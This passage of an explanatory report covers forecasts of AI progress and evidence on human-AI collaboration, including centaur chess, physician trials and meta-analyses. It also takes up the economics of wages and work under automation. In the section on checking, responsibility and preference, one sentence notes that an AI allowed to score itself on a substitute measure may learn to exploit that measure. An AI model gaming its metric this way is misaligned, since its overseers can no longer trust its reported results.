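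Forecasters disagree much more about more distant milestones. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed that this would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These dates are probably late partly because the question covers every such occupation, so a single one in which machines still lag would delay the date.

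The recent record suggests that such panels tend to predict progress later than it happens. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

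Todd had not simply assumed that progress was speeding up, and earlier in 2026 had judged it too early to tell in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But revenue and test scores are easier to count than success in every occupation, and 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast for 2050. Cotra's 2020 forecast erred in the same direction. These errors are a good reason to expect earlier dates than the panel gave, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of a shortage, because computing kept growing quickly throughout the period Todd scored.

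## When human judgement adds to what a machine can do

People who expect to keep working alongside ever better machines often say they will supply the judgement. Judgement covers at least four things, and an accounting office that uses an AI system to draft tax returns needs all of them. The client and the accountant choose a goal when they decide whether to aim for the lowest tax bill or for a return that no inspector will question. They weigh outcomes when they decide whether a doubtful deduction is worth the risk of a fine. The accountant spots a wrong answer when she notices that a trip to Lisbon, listed as a business expense, was for a wedding. She answers for the decision when she signs the return, because the client will complain to her if it is wrong.

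A more accurate machine does not make all of these unnecessary. Suppose a machine examines a mole and correctly estimates a 5 per cent chance of cancer. Removing the mole leaves a scar, while leaving it risks missing a cancer. If a patient thinks a missed cancer is L times as bad as a needless scar, she should have the mole removed when the probability of cancer, p, satisfies

p × L > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + L).

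The threshold is about 2 per cent for a patient with an L of 50, so she should have it removed, and about 9 per cent for a patient with an L of 10, so she should leave it. Each decision is right given what that patient cares about. A machine could ask patients about their fears or even predict their answers, but it would still be estimating the patient's L.

Spotting a wrong answer is easier to study than other kinds of judgement because researchers can count how often people do it. Most experiments on people working with machines measure only this kind.

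### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers that no computer was yet capable of. He compared it to a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, he spent hours converting the results to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

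Licklider concluded that computers should do the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses, chose the criteria and evaluated the results. People would also handle very unlikely situations, which together are often too probable to ignore. For example, if a hundred mishaps each have a one in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day, the chance of at least one is almost 10 per cent.

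He distinguished this partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, which engineers had meant to automate completely. People in those systems did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, and were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought machines would probably eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, and that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He cited a forecast that machines would do much military thinking on their own by 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

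### Human-computer chess

Chess has the longest record of collaboration between people and machines. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he recalls wondering what would happen if people and machines played as partners. In 1998 he introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game.

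Freestyle tournaments, which began in 2005, let teams use any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs with three computers won the first one, beating a team with a Russian grandmaster in the final. The amateurs had ratings of 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, the rating formula would give a player that far behind an expected score of

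1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)) ≈ 0.003,

or about one point in 300 games. Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' skill at making their computers examine the right positions deeply. In a passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse one.

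One tournament result could be due to chance, but a larger comparison also found some advantage for the teams. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to check about 850 performances by freestyle teams and about 850 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later engine's preferred moves. However, the teams' errors were slightly larger on average.

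The advantage did not last. In June 2007 a machine with 32 processors, playing on its own, came first among 112 participants in the main stage of a freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use engines, which has given them more time to find what the engines missed. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes one case in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). The engines of the time recommended castling, which led to an endgame with White a pawn ahead, but Edwards saw that Black could draw it by blocking the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won. The engines did not search far enough ahead to detect the difference.

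Engines based on neural networks then made such discoveries much rarer. Edwards won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In the 28th final, 87 per cent of the games were draws, according to The Washington Times (2016), and the champion said success depended on giving the computer more good ideas than the opponent did. The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws in 136 games. All ten wins occurred because one player died suddenly, as Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and ten people shared the title.

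These draws show that even the best human players no longer add enough to beat one another. They don't prove that people add nothing, because if good play by both sides leads to a draw, a strong team will usually draw with a slightly stronger one, hiding the difference between them. The games also don't compare a team with an engine playing alone, since the finalists could all use engines.

Machines now also choose between chess programs. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the human partner's main job had been to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed. It describes a newer system that combines up to ten programs, including AlphaZero, switches between them by itself, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

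*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Leela, a very strong engine, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. The study found that the pair had a high potential to outplay either partner alone, so humanlike moves may still be worth considering. But a network trained to recognise when each partner had the advantage did better than an expert. Even if human ideas still help in chess, a program may be able to supply them and decide when to use them.

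### Augmentation and synergy

A person can benefit greatly from a machine without improving on what the machine would do alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes the two with a pair of formulas. If P is performance, H the person and A the machine, then

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − the higher of P(H) and P(A).

Suppose a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, a person is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, we would expect:

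| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Person wrong** | 18 | 2 |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the machine would be right in 98 cases. If the person was wrong every time the machine was, she could never correct it, and the limit would be 90.

Real people don't always know whom to believe. Let h be the share of the 8 cases in which the person rightly overrules the machine, and f the share of the 18 in which she wrongly overrules it. The pair's score is

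90 + 8h − 18f.

If she overrules the machine in three-quarters of the 8 cases and a quarter of the 18, the pair scores 91.5. If she overrules it in only half of the 8 and still a quarter of the 18, the pair scores 89.5, which is 9.5 points better than she scores alone but half a point worse than the machine. To produce synergy, she has to overrule the machine at least 2.25 times as high a proportion of the time when it is wrong as when it is right, counting only the cases in which just one of them is right.

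This gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99 per cent of the time and the person still 80 per cent, she could correct the machine in only 0.8 cases in 100, but could replace a right answer with a wrong one in 19.8. To do more good than harm, she would have to be about 25 times as likely to overrule the machine in the first kind of case as in the second. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls human intervention here an "asymmetric error channel". To add to a machine that is usually better, a person therefore has to make different errors and know when to overrule it. Models seem to share more errors with one another than with people, so a person may be a more useful check than a second model of the same accuracy.

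### The record from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, which the researchers put on a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (pair's average − comparison average) / standard deviation,

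with a small correction for sample size. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Average g | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, when making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
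| Same, when the person was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result for creating content, such as text or images, comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although it was significantly better than the result for decisions.

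Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate why it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both, and the participants came from the same pool. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, less than the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. If the errors were independent, people who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would have scored 88 per cent on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds. People working with the AI could have outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in each task, but they did so only with the birds.

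Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Another possible reason is that people give too much weight to their own answers. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Someone who usually keeps her own answer will do well if she is better at the task than the machine and badly if she is worse, even if she can't tell when the machine is wrong.

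Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, the usual remedies, made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think it might be better to give the person and the AI only the parts of the task that each does best, but just three of the experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) was not significant.

These experiments mostly predate today's models, and they covered only tasks that people and machines could each do alone. Still, the pattern is discouraging for people who make decisions with AI, because human-AI pairs did worst when the AI was stronger, and models will outperform people at more tasks as they improve.

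### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. A new accountant will not know after one afternoon that the system reads receipts well but misunderstands family trips, though she might after a year of seeing which returns came back with corrections.

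Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers that reported the experiments. A typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. The average effect size (g) relative to the better partner was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but both estimates were compatible with zero.

Feedback seemed to matter more when people also saw explanations:

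| What people received | Average g | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations only | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This makes sense if a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not it is right, and feedback teaches them which explanations to distrust. But the better result with feedback rests on only 24 comparisons, and none of the studies randomly chose which participants got feedback. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks, although the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen differences one at a time.

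Learning can also improve a pair without producing synergy. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals. Someone who always follows the machine can only match its score. To beat it, she has to learn which of its answers are wrong, which requires feedback on individual cases. Many professions provide little such feedback, or provide it late. A tax inspector may query a return years after an accountant signed it, and nobody may ever notice a deduction the accountant forgot to claim.

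The objection is a good reason not to treat the average of −0.23 as a fixed fact about people and machines, but it does not yet show that training would make the average positive. Researchers could test this by giving feedback to a randomly chosen half of the participants and measuring everyone's performance after several weeks of practice.

### Trials with doctors

Newer medical trials using large language models show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

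The physicians in that trial could use the model as they liked. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a more structured process with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model each gave a diagnosis, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent if they saw the model's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first. Those who used ordinary reference material scored 75 per cent. The model alone scored 90 per cent, though its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. The better process apparently produced much more augmentation than in the earlier trial, as Kasparov would have expected, but no synergy.

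In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an assistant called CORA, which searches medical literature and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts also make it possible to work out how CORA would have done alone:

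| 736 decisions | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

CORA alone was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. Working with it raised the physicians' accuracy by 11.8 points but left them 4.9 points below CORA alone, a negative synergy. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the unaided physician or CORA had it would have been right in 692 decisions, or 94 per cent. That figure would have been 96 per cent if their errors had been independent, but the physicians and CORA were wrong on the same decisions more often than chance would predict.

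The physicians had some sense of when to overrule CORA. They kept 31 of their 48 right answers (65 per cent) when CORA was wrong, and 61 of their 171 wrong answers (36 per cent) when it was right. They were therefore almost twice as likely to resist bad advice as good advice, but there was so much more good advice that they needed to be over 3.5 times as likely (171/48) to do better than following CORA every time. They also changed six answers from right to wrong when CORA had agreed with them. Compared with always following CORA, they gained 31 right answers and lost 67.

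Citations made the physicians more willing to follow both good and bad advice. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34 per cent of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did.

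A lack of support was a useful warning, but it did not justify overruling CORA every time. Among the answers that seemed to have no support, exactly one of CORA and the physician was right in 75 cases, and CORA was right in 50 of those. To gain from overruling it, the physicians would have needed some further sign that it was wrong.

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model available now. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on OpenAI's GPT-5, it scored 93 per cent on a larger set of questions from the same collection. A stronger assistant would probably have helped the physicians more and made fewer errors for them to catch.

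*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) used simulated consultations, which are closer to ordinary practice. Physicians assisted by the AI had 1.24 times the odds of success of the AI alone, but the plausible range ran from 0.45 to 3.44. The trial was too small to show whether adding physicians improved or worsened the AI's results.

### Averaging forecasts

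Forecasting raises the same problem. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* lists forecasting demand among the tasks in which AI alone beat both people alone and people working with AI. But when forecasts are numerical, a computer can average them, so nobody has to decide whom to believe. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent judgements by people and AI.

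Suppose a shop wants to know how many coats it will sell. The machine's forecasts have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 coats and the buyer's have one of 15, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If the buyer's forecast gets a weight of w, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average has a squared typical error of

(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 15² + 2w(1 − w) × ρ × 10 × 15.

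With a correlation of 0.2, the best weight for the buyer is about 0.26, which reduces the typical error to 9 coats. Even a plain average reduces it to 9.8. The weaker forecaster improves the result as long as

ρ < (machine's typical error) / (person's typical error),

which is 0.67 here. Above that, the machine does best if the shop ignores the buyer. Again, a person can help without being better than the machine, provided that her errors are different enough. She also has to make her forecast before she sees the machine's, since otherwise she may copy its errors.

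### Knowledge the machine doesn't have

Most of these medical trials gave the doctor and the model the same written case, so they could not measure one of the main things a person may contribute, which is knowledge missing from the written case. A family doctor, for example, may know that a patient always plays down pain. Similarly, the accountant knew about the Lisbon wedding, which the system could not have learned from the receipts, however well it processed them.

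Such knowledge also makes it easier to tell when to overrule the system. If the accountant overrules a 90 per cent accurate system only when she knows a relevant fact that it lacks, she will seldom be wrong, so f in the earlier formula will be close to zero. Even if she catches only a quarter of the 8 errors she could correct, the pair will score 92. She may do better to trust the system on everything in the papers and spend her time on facts that aren't in them.

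This advantage lasts only while the machine lacks the fact. If the firm gave the system ten years of emails with the client, the system might find the wedding invitation. It could also learn to ask why the client was in Lisbon, and the client could supply the missing fact without the accountant's help.

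## What work stays with people

The accountant would lose part of her advantage if the system could read the client's emails, but people may keep work for reasons other than having information the system lacks. Some of the best evidence comes from software development and mathematics, where AI already does much of the work.

### Software

By September 2026 AI was making 91.3 per cent of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese website Huxiu. Yet only 11.9 per cent of the changes developers submitted for the shared code counted as autonomous, meaning a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote central parts. A change that took three short instructions counts the same as one a researcher largely rewrote, so the figure measures how often people took part but not how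 much of the work they did.

Counts of code also miss some of the most important work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees' tasks change with experience. A new employee might repair a broken export button. A more experienced one might have to find out why a network slows under heavy load, and choose how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter, which may involve no code. Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by May 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many of these decisions it was making.

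Faster coding also creates more work for the people who review the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

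The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewing changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on a smaller share of the changes, but on about two-thirds more changes in total (0.21 × 3.1 / 0.39 ≈ 1.67). Most of that increase came from having more reviewers, since the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Careful human review had become the bottleneck, and the company responded mainly by having machines do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure doesn't capture code that works now but will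 be hard to maintain.

More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Developers who used the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180 per cent more sets of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software.

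Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human effort that each later stage requires, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that effort. In the formula for combining computing with research labour, this corresponds to r = −3. If both inputs have equal weight and human effort stays at one unit, even unlimited output from AI can raise the result of a stage to at most

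0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26,

or 26 per cent above its starting level. The limit would rise if AI took over more of the later stages, as it did with reviewing at the company that He and colleagues studied.

Customers can be a bottleneck too. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

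### Mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so its success rate, counting partial progress, was about 9 per cent. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code for checking the proof, which left roughly 400 for people to check in other ways.

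A person played a larger part in a result that Google DeepMind posted on 2 December. Radar Digital reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of AI agents to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups, which measure how far a number system is from having only one way to factorise each number. A computer checked the main theorems. The result shows that a mathematician and AI agents can succeed together, but we would have to see the agents try without Pagano to know how much the guidance mattered.

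In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that the companies' push to use famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics, because the goal is understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared two months later is 17 million lines long. A mathematician who read one line every second, eight hours a day, would need 590 days to finish it and might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

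A machine can't understand a proof on a person's behalf. AI companies can reply that models will also learn to explain proofs, which would help, but someone would still have to follow the explanation. The medallists have therefore identified a part of mathematics that people can't hand over, but their argument doesn't show that anyone will pay as many people to do it. Universities and governments fund mathematicians partly for new results, and may fund fewer if machines supply those.

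### Checking, responsibility and preference

Some work may stay with people because it can't be checked automatically. A computer can verify a proof or the result of a game, but, as Huxiu points out, it has no ready test for a research direction or a choice between competing values. If developers use a substitute measure and let AI score itself, the AI may learn to exploit the measure.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human checking limits economic growth more than the cost of automation does. Suppose the accountant spends 20 minutes checking each two-dollar draft and her time costs $60 an hour. Each return then costs $22, and would still cost $20 if the draft were free. Her firm could save much more by skipping the check. But the paper warns that widespread use of unchecked agents would produce "counterfeit utility", output that seems useful but depletes the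 economy's capital.

The need for people to check a machine's work lasts only until an adequate automatic check exists. Until then, human checking is worth paying for only if the reviewer reads the changes, catches errors the machine misses, and knows when to overrule it.

Work may also stay with people because someone has to be responsible for it, as the accountant is when she signs a return. Mathematicians have a related dispute over who should be named as a paper's author. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. OpenAI names the company as the author, and Anthropic names Claude.

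A role that requires a person to take responsibility can survive while employing far fewer people. If an accountant who used to prepare three returns a day can now check and sign 24, the firm needs an eighth as many accountants, unless clients order more returns. A company can also accept responsibility itself and insure against mistakes, although the law may still require a person to be responsible in some professions.

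The preference for a person is harder to automate away. Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, doubts that it will protect much work. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, though it might cost too much to be practical. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so a machine that ran faster would not provide the same thing.

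A therapy patient mostly wants to get better and may give up her preference for a human therapist if a machine is clearly more effective, whereas a sports fan wants to watch people compete. People still follow human chess championships, though engines have outplayed every person for years. But professional sport employs few people, and most paid work is more like therapy, where the customer mostly wants the result.

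### How fast organisations change

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change, more than the abilities of machines, will determine the pace of AI's effects. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this would end in superintelligence. They are cautious partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

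The study by He and colleagues supports them on timing. The company paid for its developers' AI tools without limits, yet took ten months to double its output. Developers produced only about 12 per cent more when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain from their own use came as they used it more. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

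Others expect machines to do whole jobs. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop where this was a central disagreement. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. Forethought, a research organisation, writes that many researchers expect AI to be able to do every task in AI research within years or decades. A company with such systems could set up a team of agents without retraining its staff or waiting for human reviewers.

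He and colleagues' results also partly support this side, since automated review overtook human review within months. But the company still relied on people to decide what to build. The disagreement depends largely on whether machines will learn to make such open-ended decisions well. If they do, AI laboratories will probably change fastest, because they control their own procedures, while hospitals and courts will have to wait for new laws and public consent.

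### Comparative advantage

Even a machine that is better at everything can leave work for people if there aren't enough machines. Suppose that one hour of a chip's time, or one hour of a person's, can produce either of these amounts:

| | Research | Care |
|---|---|---|
| One chip-hour | 100 units | 2 units |
| One human hour | 1 unit | 1 unit |

The chip is better at both research and care. But each unit of care displaces 50 units of research if a chip provides it, and only one if a person does. Because the person gives up less research to provide care, she has a comparative advantage in it.

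Suppose a town has ten chip-hours and ten human hours, and needs ten units of care. If people provide the care and chips do the research, the town gets 1,000 units of research. If chips provide the care, it takes five chip-hours. The other five produce 500 units of research and the people add ten, for a total of 510. The town gets almost twice as much research when people provide the care, even though chips would be better at it.

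This argument is correct, but it doesn't guarantee good wages. A chip can provide one unit of care in half an hour, so nobody who can rent one will pay a carer more than the price of half a chip-hour for an hour's work. If a chip-hour costs $60, she can earn at most $30 an hour. If chips become plentiful and the price drops to $3, she can earn at most $1.50. Better software also lowers the limit. If a chip-hour could provide 20 units of care, her hour would be worth at most a twentieth of a chip-hour. She may earn even less if the town has more carers than it needs.

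This limit applies to work that machines can already do, such as drafting a routine tax return, but not yet to carers' work, because today's machines can't look after a frail person.

### Restrepo's model of wages

Restrepo extends this argument to the long run, in an economy where a finite amount of computing can do any kind of valuable work. He divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise its price rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts.

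Machines eventually do some of all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. In the example, chips leave care to people as long as one unit of care is worth less than 50 units of research. As chips multiply, research grows and care doesn't, so people will give up more and more research for a unit of care. Once the price reaches 50, it pays to use chips for care too, and they hold the price there. From then on,

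wage = value of one unit of computing × computing needed to replace the person's work.

For supplementary work that machines don't do, the wage is below this amount, since otherwise the work would be worth automating. Fortune (2026) presents Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. He is more cautious and calls this an "intriguing possibility". People would keep these jobs, but a job that isn't worth automating can't pay well relative to the economy as a whole.

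Wages don't fall to zero in the model. Computing loses value as it becomes plentiful, but only down to a fixed level, because more of it always produces more output. Wages level off while the economy keeps growing, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. That share can be no larger than

people's computing / (machines' computing + people's computing),

where people's computing is the amount needed to replace them all. If it takes 10^15 operations a second to replace each of eight billion people, the total is 8 × 10^24. The world's AI chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^22 in January 2026, about one five-hundredth as many. If their capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would equal people's after about seven years and exceed it a hundredfold after about twelve. Workers could then receive at most half of all income, and later 1 per cent, provided that AI could do all their work by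 then. Slower growth in chips or electricity would push these dates back.

Scarce chips would also make the change gentler. If computing is the limit, companies first automate the tasks that need the least computing, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful and methods are the limit, a new method can automate a profession's last task as soon as it arrives, and wages in that profession drop at once.

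*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would keep an essential task that machines could never do, even with unlimited computing. If machines could do a physical task, but only with a great deal of computing, people are sure to keep it only while computing stays limited.

### Korinek and Suh's race

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the building of machines. They divide all work into small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the whole. Let f be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and a machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do, then

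output = 1 / (f²/K + (1 − f)²/L)

until f reaches K / (K + L). Up to that point, people do only the tasks that machines can't, and their labour is scarce. Beyond it, some have to compete with machines, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. With one worker, the wage is:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 3 machines | Wage with 9 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
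| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. With three machines, wages collapse by the time 75 per cent of tasks are automated, whereas with nine, the worker at that stage earns four times the wage before automation. Once machines can do every task, wages collapse however many machines there are.

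Restrepo argues that total wages will be at least as high as before AI. His proof imagines that a representative group of workers sets up a zone without AI and produces what people produced before AI. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, a competitive market would already have led them to do so. The table is consistent with his claim, since the wage under full automation, 1.00, is the same as with no automation. Korinek and Suh seem to contradict him because they compare that wage with the peak in between. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that today's economy is already partly automated, so Restrepo's comparison with no automation doesn't show that today's workers will gain from further automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

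Korinek and Suh also consider what would happen if society reserved some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

### The cost of living, energy and land

Comparative advantage ensures that a person has something to trade, but she may not be able to live on what she gets for it. The carer who earns at most $1.50 an hour makes no more than $12 in an eight-hour day. If food and rent cost her $40 a day, she can't support herself, even though the town is using her time efficiently. Cheaper goods would help only if their prices fell as fast as her pay.

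Restrepo suggests sharing the income from computing through a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource. Either could support people whose wages were too low, because the economy as a whole would be much richer. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI might gain overwhelming political power, which would make such policies harder to adopt.

People may have a long time to adapt, because automation that is technically possible can cost too much. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs may fall faster than that for work that language models do. If costs halve every year, they take ten years to fall a thousandfold. If they fell sixfold a year, as the computing needed for a given ability does, they would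 take less than four. Thompson and colleagues also gave, as an example of slow progress, a puzzle test on which the best model scored 16 per cent. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra had almost completed the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3.

Machines and people may also compete for energy and land. People in Restrepo's zone without AI would need fields and electricity, and would have to outbid companies that wanted the land and power for data centres. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, but argues that AI would help expand their supply and that wages and rents combined would still rise. That rise would not necessarily help tenants, who pay rent rather than receive it. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, growth eventually stops and wages collapse.

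Competition for land is a distant problem. Solar panels for a one-gigawatt data centre cover about 100 square kilometres. Data centres using 1,000 gigawatts, roughly 18 times the average for all data centres in 2025, would therefore need 100,000 square kilometres, an area equal to less than 1 per cent of the world's cropland. Competition for electricity is much closer, because households can face higher bills when their local grid needs expensive new lines, long before any machine competes for their jobs.
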